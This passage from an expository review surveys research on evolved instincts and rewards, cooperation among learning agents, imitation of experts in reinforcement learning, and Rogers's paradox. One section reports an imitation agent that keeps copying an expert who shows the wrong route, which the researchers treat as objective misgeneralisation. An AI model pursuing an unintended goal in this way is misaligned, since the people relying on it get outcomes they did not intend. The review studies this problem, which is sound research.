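| Evolved instinct with a random starting policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Random starting policy, no instinct | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The instinct accounts for only part of the difference between 0.05 and 75.9 violations. Policies that evolved without an instinct were just as safe but seldom reached their goals, so what the instinct added was the ability to travel safely. Each goal is 0.64 units from the centre, so an agent that stood still for 20 steps would score about −12.7, and the policies without an instinct averaged only a little better.

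The instinct was also less reliable with an unfamiliar policy. It prevented only a little over half of the violations when combined with a random policy. It had evolved alongside a particular policy and, as the two researchers later explained, had adapted to how that policy behaved near hazards.

They addressed this problem the following year. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, let the instinct see the action that the policy was about to take, so that it could respond to any policy. They also replaced evolution with ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator where collisions did no harm. A policy first learned to reach a goal in a world without hazards. The experimenters then froze it, added hazards and trained the instinct to keep it out of them. The instinct's reward was

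r = (1 − 100h) × m × g × 15

where h is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, m is the share of control left to the policy, and g is the progress made towards the goal. Suppose the agent moves 0.01 units closer. If it is safe, the instinct earns 0.15 for leaving the policy in full control and only 0.03 for leaving it a fifth, so there is a cost to interfering needlessly. If the agent is in a hazard, full control for the policy costs the instinct 14.85. As published, the formula has an odd gap. An agent that moves away from the goal during a collision earns the instinct a positive reward, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. This may have mattered little, since the frozen policy was good at heading for the goal.

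The instinct then protected untrained policies as they learned two other tasks, pressing the correct button and pushing a box to a target. In ten runs of the button task, the protected policies had a median of 608 collisions over roughly 64,500 training episodes. Policies without an instinct collided far more often, even those that had already practised avoiding hazards on the first task. The protected agents moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward on the button task, and hazards sometimes blocked their way.

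In both versions, learning can change what the agent does in safe places but not how the instinct reacts to danger. This helps only when the instinct detects the danger. Grbic and Risi assume that hazards look the same in every task. A new kind of hazard might not trigger the instinct, and experience would not correct this. The same might happen with a familiar hazard in a different colour if the agent relied on colour.

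A more recent method restricts the learner's choices instead of correcting them. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a learning agent adjusts the controls of a machine that must not tilt too far, but it can choose only settings that keep the machine within safe limits. Choosing among these settings at random reduced performance, but the worst tilt was about the same as with the trained policy. By comparison, a random policy combined with the evolved instinct of 2020 entered hazards 33 times. However, engineers can list safe settings only if they already know what makes the machine unsafe, and Grbic and Risi developed their method for cases where engineers don't know this.

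### Why the best reward is not fitness

The third approach lets the agent change all its behaviour and fixes only what it finds rewarding. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network was an early example of an evolved reward function. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed that other reward functions can do better than one that simply rewards whatever increases fitness.

They distinguish the reward function r, which guides an agent's learning, from a fitness function F, which scores its whole life. If h is the history of an agent that learned with reward r in some environment, the optimal reward is

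r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

with the average taken over all the environments that the agent might be born into. Since h depends on how the agent learns and how long it lives, the best reward for one kind of agent may be wrong for another.

Their first experiment took place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these corners differed between agents' worlds. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating satisfied its hunger for one step. Drinking did not add fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The agents learned with the same kind of table as Keßler's forager and lived for 75,000 steps.

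Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gains 0.04 in reward by drinking, although drinking does not directly increase its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one also penalised thirst in hungry agents. When the penalty was much larger, agents drank enough but did not eat often enough.

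A hunger-based reward could work in principle, since with unlimited time an agent using this learning method would discover that drinking makes later meals possible. But an agent has only one life, and drinking helps it eat only indirectly. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. Thirst prevented eating in every world, so that knowledge could be inborn, but the location of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it.

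A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The grid contained two boxes, and an agent could eat only if it opened a closed box and ate the food immediately, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning the skill then.

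These experiments tested every candidate reward instead of using an evolutionary search, which is possible only with a short list of rewards, but the argument is more general. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the earlier results as evidence that a good choice of reward can partly make up for an agent's limited computing power. An agent with enough time and computing power to work out every consequence would need less of this help.

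An inborn reward also creates a goal that can outlast its usefulness. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, these agents would still interrupt their meals to drink. In a new world, they would still learn the way to the water, even though they no longer needed it. Under the definition of values given earlier, they value drinking for its own sake.

### Rewards that depend on other agents

Inborn rewards can also concern others, like the social drives in Byrnes's theory. In social dilemmas, what benefits an individual now can harm its group later, and agents that learn only from their own reward usually fail to cooperate. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) asked whether evolution could produce a reward that would lead such agents to cooperate.

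The experiments used two five-player games, each lasting 1,000 steps. Players earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a greedy group soon strips the orchard bare. Players can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the victim.

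A player's total reward is

total reward = points from the game + u(f)

The list f contains one number for each player, showing how well that player has been doing. A reward network with two hidden units converts the list into the intrinsic reward u, which might be pleasure or displeasure at another player's success. In the main version, each number is a running total of recent points that fades by 2.5% per step. An alternative version uses the points each player expects to earn in future.

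Over many games, each player's policy network learns to obtain more total reward while its reward network stays the same. On a slower timescale, evolution copies the more successful reward networks with slight changes. If a reward network makes a policy generous, that generosity may bring in apples only much later, and evolution can account for this delay better than a learner that responds mainly to recent rewards.

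Wang and colleagues varied whether players shared a reward network and how they were grouped. In some runs, each player had its own reward network, which evolved according to that player's points. In others, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which evolved according to the group's total points, while their policies still competed for individual success. The researchers grouped players either at random or by how cooperative they had recently been.

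| Reward network | How players met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | No points overall in Cleanup; orchard quickly stripped in Harvest |
| None | Matched by cooperativeness | No improvement |
| Individual | At random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| Individual | Matched by cooperativeness | High scores in both games |
| Shared, using recent points | At random | High scores in both games |
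| Shared, using expected points | At random | Better than no network, but lower and less stable |

Giving players a capacity to care about others was therefore not enough. When each player had its own network and random partners, generous players benefited whoever they met, and selection favoured selfish networks. Matching removed that disadvantage because generous players met one another. The shared network removed it because fitness depended on the group's success. To that extent, the experimenters built in the cooperation themselves, but evolution still had to find a reward that produced it. That reward worked about as well as an aversion to inequality that researchers had earlier designed by hand.

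The expected-points version probably did worse because the reward network received poor information until players learned to predict their own points. In Harvest, groups using expected points also fined one another more often and divided the apples less equally than groups using recent points.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for the network to reward players when others earned rewards. In Harvest, the network had two strong components with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way of discouraging over-harvesting. It therefore seems unlikely that either instinct would transfer to the other game. In Harvest, a player with the Cleanup network might be rewarded when its neighbours over-harvest. Its policy could still learn, but from an unsuitable reward.

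The players might also do badly with unfamiliar partners. All five players in a game had the same shared network, so selection never tested it among players without one. A lone player whose network rewarded it for others' success might clean the water while everyone else ate. Players had access to one another's exact points, and Wang and colleagues suggest replacing these with a signal like a smile or a frown, which could be hard to read or even deceptive. They add that in people the shared network might correspond to a cultural norm instead of a gene, since norms can spread through the success of groups.

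*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) limits generosity to relatives instead. An agent's reward includes the rewards of others, weighted by the proportion of genes they have in common. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its victim nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the players share three of their four genes, each adds three-quarters of the other's points to its own:

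| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 | 0 + 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 |
| Defect | 5 + 0.75 × 0 = 5 | 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 |

Cooperation now has the higher payoff in both columns. If two players share no genes, the extra terms are zero and the original dilemma returns, so this instinct gives them no reason to cooperate.

Reputation can extend cooperation beyond relatives, and agents can learn to assign it during their lives. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to rate their neighbours' behaviour and adjust their own rewards based on these ratings. They kept cooperating even when the temptation to defect was very strong. Norms that the designers fixed in advance did not produce cooperation in the same kind of population.

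## Agents that learn to imitate an expert

The players in Cleanup and Harvest responded to how well others were doing. An agent can also use others as a source of information, as Keßler's foragers did when they followed the expert. Those foragers were programmed to follow, but reinforcement learning can also produce this behavior, even in an agent that receives no reward for copying.

The most detailed demonstration comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to follow an expert through a landscape new to the agent, and to repeat the expert's route after the expert had left.

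### A hidden order of goals

The agent moves around GoalCycle3D, a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles to walk around and barriers to jump over. Coloured spheres mark the goals. The agent perceives its surroundings through a laser scanner with 196 rays. Each ray detects the type and distance of the object it hits and, if the object is a goal, its colour.

An episode lasts 1,800 steps. The agent earns a point for the first goal it enters and another for each further goal it enters in the correct order. If it enters a wrong goal, it loses a point and has to carry on as if that goal were its first. The goals form a circuit, so an agent that knows the order can keep scoring until the episode ends. The order and positions of the goals change with each episode, and nothing in the landscape reveals the order.

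A circuit of n goals can start at any of them, which leaves (n − 1)! different circuits. The correct one counts in both directions, so the chance of guessing a correct order is

2 / (n − 1)!

| Goals | Possible circuits | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| 5 | 24 | 2/24 = 1/12 |
| 6 | 120 | 2/120 = 1/60 |

With four goals, for example, two of the three remaining goals are acceptable after the first. That choice sets the direction, so only one of the last two goals is then correct, which gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

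The agent shares the landscape with an expert, a bot programmed with the correct order. The bot walks the circuit whether or not the agent follows it.

### How reward can teach imitation

An agent that happens to follow the bot through two or three goals scores points, and reinforcement learning then makes following more likely. The order of the goals changes every episode, so no fixed route keeps working, but following the bot works every time.

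This depends on the bot having information that the agent cannot see. An earlier version of the study, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues' *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), includes a short proof that an agent cannot learn imitation from reward in a fully observed tabular setting. There, the agent sees everything that affects its reward and keeps a separate table entry for every situation. The proof also assumes that the expert does not change the rewards, for instance by eating the food.

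Suppose each sphere displayed its place in the order. An agent that had just left number 2 and saw number 3 on its left should turn left, wherever the bot was. Its table would have separate entries for turning left with the bot nearby and with the bot far away, but both would settle on the same estimate, so the agent would not learn from reward to pay attention to the bot.

GoalCycle3D meets neither condition. The order is hidden, and a neural network has no separate entry for each situation, so it has to treat similar situations alike. Keßler's foragers, by contrast, learned with tables in a world where each square's average reward stayed the same, which is close to the setting of the proof. Their designers had to supply the social rule. The proof concerns what reward favours in the end, so a built-in rule can still speed up learning, as it did for the foragers.

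The DeepMind agent learned to imitate during more than 300 hours of training, which adjusted the weights of its network. The weights stay fixed during a test, so the agent has to hold anything it picks up from an expert in its memory, a part of the network whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Engineers usually use "imitation learning" to mean a different method, in which they train a program on recorded demonstrations of a task until it reproduces them. A new task then requires new recordings and more training.

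### Measuring what the expert passes on

A high score does not prove that an agent learned anything from the expert, since it might have found the order alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore compare the agent's scores under three conditions, in tasks that it did not meet in training:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

CT stands for cultural transmission. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score alone. E is the expert's own score. If the expert scores 20, four imaginary agents might do as follows:

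| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A value of 0.75 is therefore ambiguous, and so is zero, which an agent also gets if it never scores. The metric works best alongside separate tests of memory.

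An agent could reach even a high value without imitating the expert. It might become bolder in company, for example, and then work out the order without using anything the expert did. Psychologists rule this out in animals by using a task with two equally good solutions and showing each animal only one. Dawson and Foss introduced the method in 1965, in a study of budgerigars. GoalCycle3D suits this test because a circuit works equally well in either direction. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit that the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown. An agent that ignored the bot's route would have matched its direction only about half the time.

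This is strong evidence that information passed from the bot to the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent remembered a path across the ground, a sequence of goals, or something else. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the goals just as the expert leaves, since only an agent that knew the sequence would still succeed. They define imitation as copying body movements, so an agent that remembered the sequence and found its own way would be closer to emulation.

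### What each ingredient contributes

To find out what the agent needed, the researchers trained versions of it that each lacked one ingredient. Three of these versions scored zero.

One agent had, instead of a memory, a network of the same size that started afresh at every step, so it could not connect what it saw with earlier events. Another agent had no expert to imitate. It learned to avoid the goals because most guesses lose points and it never discovered through random exploration that the goals had a correct order.

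The third version lacked what Bhoopchand and colleagues call the attention loss. A loss is a measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The network predicts the other player's position from its memory, and the attention loss measures how wrong that prediction is. This loss has ten times the weight of the agent's main learning objective. Training uses the true position only to calculate the error, so the agent never receives it as an input and does not need it in a test. Without the attention loss, the agent ignored the bot, even though the bot was walking the correct circuit in front of it.

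With expert dropout, there is a small chance at every step of training that the expert will disappear or, if it is already hidden, come back. At the initial setting, this happens about 20 times per episode. An agent that trained with the expert always present learned to follow sooner but, like Keßler's simplest followers, did badly once the expert had gone, because it had never needed to remember anything.

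With these four ingredients, an agent training in a small, empty world with four goals went through four stages. It explored with little success, then learned to follow the bot, and then to remember the route when the bot was hidden. CT rose to 0.75 and then towards 1. In the last stage, the agent no longer needed the bot, so CT fell back towards zero while the agent's score kept rising. The agent tried different orders of the goals, found the correct one and completed the circuit more efficiently than the bot, which always walks through the centre of a goal although touching the edge is enough. Agents that trained alone never discovered this strategy, so the agent seems to have needed to imitate before it could learn to experiment.

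Imitation therefore earns the most reward only while it is the best way to find the order. The last component, automatic domain randomisation, keeps imitation the best way by making the tasks harder as the agent improves. It controls seven settings, including the size of the world, the number of obstacles and the speed of the bot. Each setting has a range, which widens when CT at the edge of the range rises above 0.85 and narrows when it falls below 0.75. An agent that trained on the hardest worlds from the start hardly learned. Another, which trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds, reached only about half the full agent's CT in complex worlds.

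This also stops the agent from reaching the fourth stage. The researchers chose this because they wanted to study imitation, but it means that training kept their best agent dependent on experts.

### A partly instinctive imitator

Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that cultural transmission can be learned from individual reward alone, given suitable experience and a few biases. One of these biases came from the designers, who decided in advance that other players were worth tracking and built this into training through an attention loss. An agent trained without that loss learned nothing, even with the same reward and the same expert.

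This is closest to a bias in attention, one of the four places for an instinct described earlier. The agent gets no reward for watching the bot and has no built-in tendency to approach it, so it still has to discover that following the bot is useful. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the attention loss to the inborn tendency of people and many animals to look at moving living things. The comparison is loose because an infant is born with its bias, while the agent's network starts with random weights and acquires the bias gradually during training. Still, the agent's bias is a social preference that comes from the designers and not from the agent's experience of reward.

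The bias can be detected in the trained network's activity. For the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the researchers recorded the activity of the network's 512 memory units over 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to judge from it whether the expert was present. For agents trained with the attention loss, the classifier was accurate and relied on very few units, which the researchers call social neurons. For an agent trained without that loss, accuracy was low and no unit stood out.

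The researchers also replaced the activity of some units with random values to see which ones the classifier needed. These changes affected only the classifier's input, not the agent, so they show that the memory contains the information but not whether the agent uses it. Finding the information there is unsurprising after so much training to track the other player. A separate "goal neuron" became active whenever the agent entered a goal, whether or not it earned a point.

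### Following a person and remembering the route

The agent trained only with bots, but the researchers also tested it with recordings of a person. A team member who knew the correct order recorded a walk through each test circuit, and the program replayed it beside the agent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that CT reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four goals, although the agent had never trained with four goals or in worlds that large. CT was lower with five goals.

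Only one person took part, so it is largely unclear how the agent would cope with other people. A recording also cannot react to the agent. Someone walking beside it in real time might slow down when it fell behind, or get in its way.

The agent's memory lasted longer than its training required. In one test, the expert was present for 900 steps and then absent for 8,100, in a world that otherwise stayed the same. Whether it had watched a bot or the human recording, the agent continued to score well for several more periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps in all. However, in games with six goals and a circuit that crossed itself many times, the agent could follow the expert perfectly but could not remember the whole route.

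### When the expert is wrong

The 2022 version of the study added random movements to the expert bot, a kind of noise the agent had never experienced in training. The agent could still work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and could still follow the bot successfully with 50%.

An expert that is consistently wrong is a more serious problem. When the bot demonstrated an incorrect order, the agent followed the bot and repeated the same route after it left, losing points as it went. The agent's network receives the latest reward as an input, so the agent had the information to detect the mistake.

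Bhoopchand and colleagues treat this as a safety problem called objective misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a different aim from the intended one in new situations. In training, following the expert and collecting points almost always went together, so reward could not teach the agent which mattered. The earlier example of an expert that wants food and a learner that wants company has the same ambiguity. The researchers suggest, but did not test, training with a variety of experts, some unreliable and some with different goals, so that the agent learns when and whom to copy.

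The method has been shown to work only for navigation. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect it to extend to other tasks that repeat a sequence of choices, such as cooking, but they list several conditions that GoalCycle3D meets: the first reward is easy to find, episodes are short, the correct order never changes during an episode, and no mistake is irreversible. The last condition may be the hardest to meet elsewhere, because a cook that copies a wrong step may ruin the meal, while an agent that follows a misguided expert around GoalCycle3D loses only a few points. Training also requires a competent expert, and for many tasks nobody can write a simple script that acts as one. Trained agents could instead serve as experts for the next generation.

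### Experts that also have to explore

GoalCycle3D is based on a simpler world, a 13 by 13 grid that Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) designed in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* to penalize learning alone. It has three identical-looking goals, and only one direction around them is correct. An agent earns a point for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal in the correct order, and loses 1.5 points for a mistake. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards and go back to red after a mistake, so a learner can see who is doing well, which gives it a basis for prestige bias.

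The experts are skilled agents that are not told the order and must discover it anew in each episode. They learned to do this by training with a penalty that started small and gradually increased. Once an expert has found the order, an onlooker that does not know it can still benefit from imitating the expert.

Agents that trained alone all learned to enter one goal and stop, for a total of one point. After the first goal, a random choice between the other two is right half the time, so it earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. A skilled agent takes this risk because one guess reveals the order for the rest of the episode, but a beginner loses points before it has learned to use that information.

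Surprisingly, ordinary reinforcement learners did no better with experts beside them. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with the rule that many such learners use to update their policies:

change in policy ∝ Σ R_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

R_t is the reward the agent collects after step t, and the term after it is the adjustment that would make the move a_t more likely in situation s_t. If a beginner watches an expert open a door with a key but gets no reward itself in that episode, every R_t is zero, so the whole sum is zero and the beginner learns nothing from the demonstration.

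Their solution was to give the network a second task, predicting what the agent will see next. The error is the average difference between the predicted view and the actual one:

J = average of |s_(t+1) − ŝ_(t+1)|

When the expert does something unexpected, the network's error in predicting the next view is large, and the network learns from that error even without a reward. To predict the next view well, it has to anticipate what the expert will do. This prediction objective is a weaker social bias than DeepMind's attention loss, because it applies to everything in view and does not single out other agents.

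With this addition, most of the learners outscored the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful learners waited while an expert incurred the penalties of finding the order, and then followed it. This free-riding on the expert's exploration raised their own scores but would not work if everyone waited.

Without further training, the social learners could also follow unfamiliar experts through a four-goal version of the game and a maze. Programs that had learned by copying recorded moves did worse in these worlds than the experts they had copied. In the maze, the social learners still did better than the other methods when two agents moving at random accompanied the experts. Less skilled experts were less useful. Learners trained beside them still outscored solitary agents, but only one in five surpassed its experts. Learners that faced no penalty for mistakes did not come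 to rely on experts.

One of the social learners could initially solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 episodes with experts it had come to depend on them and stopped exploring whenever they were absent. Ndousse and colleagues then continued training the same agent from that point, leaving it alone in 75% of the remaining episodes. It kept its ability to use experts, and on its own it outperformed agents that had always trained alone. This method varies the expert's presence between episodes, whereas expert dropout varies it within an episode. That difference probably explains why only the DeepMind agent could remember a demonstration it had just seen.

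### Passing on estimates without reading minds

None of these agents needs an explicit model of what the expert wants or believes. Psychologists often assume that people learn from one another by inferring such things, which takes a lot of computation. Keßler and colleagues designed their grid study, published in April 2026, to see how much agents could learn from simple social cues without making these inferences.

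At the end of 1,000 simulations, all the social learners except the simplest followers had tables of expected rewards closer to the expert's than solitary learners did, especially near the rewards. For learners that added a bonus to the expert's moves, the similarity is partly built in, because those moves tend to have high values in the expert's own table.

The followers that kept a map are more informative because no social rule altered their tables. They followed the expert along its routes and learned their estimates from their own rewards and rehearsals. Their maps came to resemble the expert's more closely than a solitary learner's map did.

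Keßler and colleagues did not include a learner that inferred the expert's goals, so they cannot say how much such inference would help. They also tuned the social learners' settings for the 10 episodes with the expert, but tuned the solitary learners' settings for all 20. This may have exaggerated the collapse of the simplest followers, because their settings were not chosen to work after the expert left.

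In a further experiment, the researchers swapped two of the rewards when the expert left, so part of what the learners had picked up was now wrong. Nearly all of them scored worse at first. Those that had used bonuses were particularly at risk, because the bonuses still favored the old rewards. But every learner with a map recovered within the ten remaining episodes, as new rewards corrected its table. The DeepMind agent's weights were fixed when it saw a wrong demonstration, and its training had given it little practice in disregarding an expert, so it kept losing points.

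## When copying pays and when knowledge accumulates

Copied information can go out of date, as it did when Keßler and colleagues swapped the rewards. If nearly everyone copies, few agents are left to discover that the world has changed. In a simple model from anthropology, this problem can cancel out the whole benefit of copying.

### Rogers's paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment with two possible states, each suited to a different behaviour. In the version used here, a snerdwump gains one unit of fitness if its behaviour suits the current state and loses one if it doesn't. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which the environment is equally likely to be in either state.

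Some snerdwumps learn alone. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort reduces their payoff by c. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which doesn't reduce their payoff. If c is 0.2 and u is 0.1, a lone learner's payoff is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whatever anyone else does.

A copier's payoff depends on how many others copy. Every copied behaviour goes back to a lone learner in some earlier generation. If there has been no disturbance since then, the behaviour is still right and earns 1. If there has been one, the behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, so it earns nothing on average. Taking all the possible ages of the information into account, and writing p for the share of copiers, the payoff is

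copier's payoff = (1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Lone learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Everyone | 0 | – | 0 |

A population with 20% copiers does slightly better than one with none, but it can't stay that way. Copiers earn more than lone learners, so they leave more offspring and become more common until the two payoffs are equal. This happens when

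p = 1 − (1 − c)u / [(1 − u)c]

which is 1 − 0.08/0.18, or about 56%. At that point copiers are right 90% of the time, using information that is 2.25 generations old on average. Everyone earns 0.8, exactly as if nobody copied.

A more stable environment doesn't raise the average. If u falls to 0.01, copied information stays useful for longer, but copiers then increase to 96% of the population and the average is still 0.8.

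Biologists call this result Rogers's paradox, because it conflicts with the common belief that culture evolved by making people better off. Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless. If it is useful, the reason must be something the model leaves out, and he lists several candidates: snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals or useful behaviours, they don't judge how good the available information is before deciding how to learn, and they never improve what they copy, so its value can only decay.

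### Copying first and checking afterwards

The best-known solution is to let one individual do both kinds of learning. A "critical social learner" copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour doesn't work.

Learning this way could raise the snerdwumps' average payoff from 0.8 to 0.99 if they all did it and checking didn't reduce their payoff. A disturbance has a 10% chance of happening and leaves the environment in its old state half the time, so a copied behaviour is wrong in only 5% of cases. Learning alone in those cases reduces the payoff by 0.2, which averages to 0.01 across all cases.

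If checking lowers a snerdwump's payoff, the population still does better than lone learners as long as the reduction is below 0.19. But a snerdwump that copied without checking would get a payoff of 0.90 in this population. Once checking lowers the payoff by more than 0.09, snerdwumps that copy without checking do better than those that check, and can spread.

Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, found a similar limit in a simulation of 6,400 individuals on a grid. The simulation included critical learners and "conditional" learners, which try to learn alone and copy only if they fail. Both could raise average fitness above that of lone learners, but under some conditions plain copiers still outcompeted them. When individuals copied their neighbours and offspring settled nearby, plain copying could spread even while lowering average fitness below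 that of lone learners.

According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, the theorists Boyd and Richerson pointed out that Rogers's result is not a paradox if the only benefit of copying is that it spares individuals from learning for themselves. Copying can benefit a population if it also improves the information that individuals get from their own learning. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, the population benefits because agents have limited mental resources and those that combine copying with individual learning can specialise.

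The paradox may also apply to people who learn from AI systems. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could learn alone, copy one another or copy an AI system. The AI system learned from the whole population at once, so at each step it was right as often as the average person had been. With or without it, about 58% of people had the right behaviour in the long run. Making the AI system easier or more reliable to copy than other people didn't change this figure. The researchers stress that their model is highly simplified. Its AI system also makes no discoveries, so it can only spread what people have already found.

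### A tournament of learning strategies

Snerdwumps choose between only two behaviours and cannot decide when to copy. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) held a tournament with a €10,000 prize to find out how a more flexible agent should learn. They received 104 strategies, mostly from academics but also from school students.

The strategies competed on a "many-armed bandit", a kind of slot machine with 100 levers. Each lever stood for a behaviour with its own payoff. Most payoffs were low and a few were high, and under the standard conditions each had a 1% chance per round of changing to a new random value. In every round, an agent's strategy chose one of three moves:

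- **Innovate** revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
- **Observe** showed the agent a behaviour that another agent was performing, with a rough estimate of its payoff. Sometimes the agent picked up the wrong behaviour.
- **Exploit** performed a behaviour that the agent knew and collected its payoff.

Only Exploit earned anything, so an agent gave up one round of earnings each time it played Innovate or Observe. In Rogers's model, by contrast, an agent gave up less by copying than by learning on its own.

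Each simulation had 100 agents, and each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying per round. A new agent replaced each one that died. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to be its parent, and it usually inherited its parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. Strategies first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under many conditions.

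The most successful strategies used Observe for at least 95% of their learning, although most earlier theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and independent learning would do best. The winner, *discountmachine*, hardly ever used Innovate. The organisers hadn't expected copying to do so well, especially since agents learned nothing new from 53% of Observe moves in the first stage, usually because they already knew the behaviour.

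### Why copying was worth so much

Agents chose the best behaviour they knew whenever they used Exploit, so anyone who observed them saw a selection of good behaviours. The size of this advantage follows from how the tournament set its payoffs. If the average behaviour is worth 1, the best of n behaviours is worth on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

Copying an agent that knows five behaviours therefore yields an average payoff of about 2.28, before allowing for errors and changes, compared with only 1 for Innovate. The copier doesn't need to know who is successful, and can even copy an agent at random, provided that agent has picked its behaviour from at least two options. When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, social learning performed poorly.

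Copying alone wasn't enough to win, though, and many strategies that copied a lot did badly. Good strategies spent little time on any kind of learning. They learned mainly when payoffs dropped, which suggested that the environment had changed, and otherwise kept using behaviors they had already learned.

*Discountmachine*, which Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap designed, also took the age of its information into account. It shared this formula with the runner-up:

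expected payoff = w(1 − p)ⁱ + m[1 − (1 − p)ⁱ]

Here w is the payoff the agent remembers, i is the number of rounds since the agent learned of that payoff, p is the estimated chance of change per round, and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose an agent saw a behaviour earn 10 points ten rounds ago, the average behaviour earns 2, and p is 0.05. There is a 60% chance that the payoff hasn't changed, so the agent expects about 6.8 points. After 50 rounds it would expect only 2.6, and might do better to look for something else.

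The organisers then recoded *discountmachine* to use Innovate in place of Observe. This version came last among the finalists. In direct competition with the original, it could not establish itself until each payoff's chance of changing in every round reached 50%.

Rogers's problem remained, however. Strategies that won the tournament tended to produce low average payoffs in populations where every agent used them. They depended on other strategies to find new behaviours, much as copying snerdwumps depend on lone learners. In a population of pure copiers, new behaviours could enter only through copying mistakes. When the organisers removed these mistakes, payoffs fell. *Discountmachine* still won mixed contests without copying mistakes, because its rivals found new behaviours.

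The tournament's organisers, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), later found in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that populations that copied more knew more behaviours and remembered them for longer, although they performed fewer at any one time. This unused knowledge could help after the environment changed. But all 100 behaviours existed from the start and no agent could improve one, so the tournament could show that knowledge lasted but not that one generation built on another's.

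### Generations against a single long life

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learners could build on what earlier generations had learned. In the imitation studies by DeepMind and by Ndousse and colleagues, knowledge had passed only once, from an expert to a learner.

Their criterion for success is stricter than improvement from one generation to the next. If each generation learns for T steps, the latest agents after G generations should outperform one agent that has learned alone for G × T steps. This comparison controls for the total amount of practice, which could otherwise explain the later generations' success.

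The agents faced three tasks, all with hidden information that a predecessor's behaviour could reveal:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | Predict a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits | +1 for a correct digit, −1 for a wrong one |
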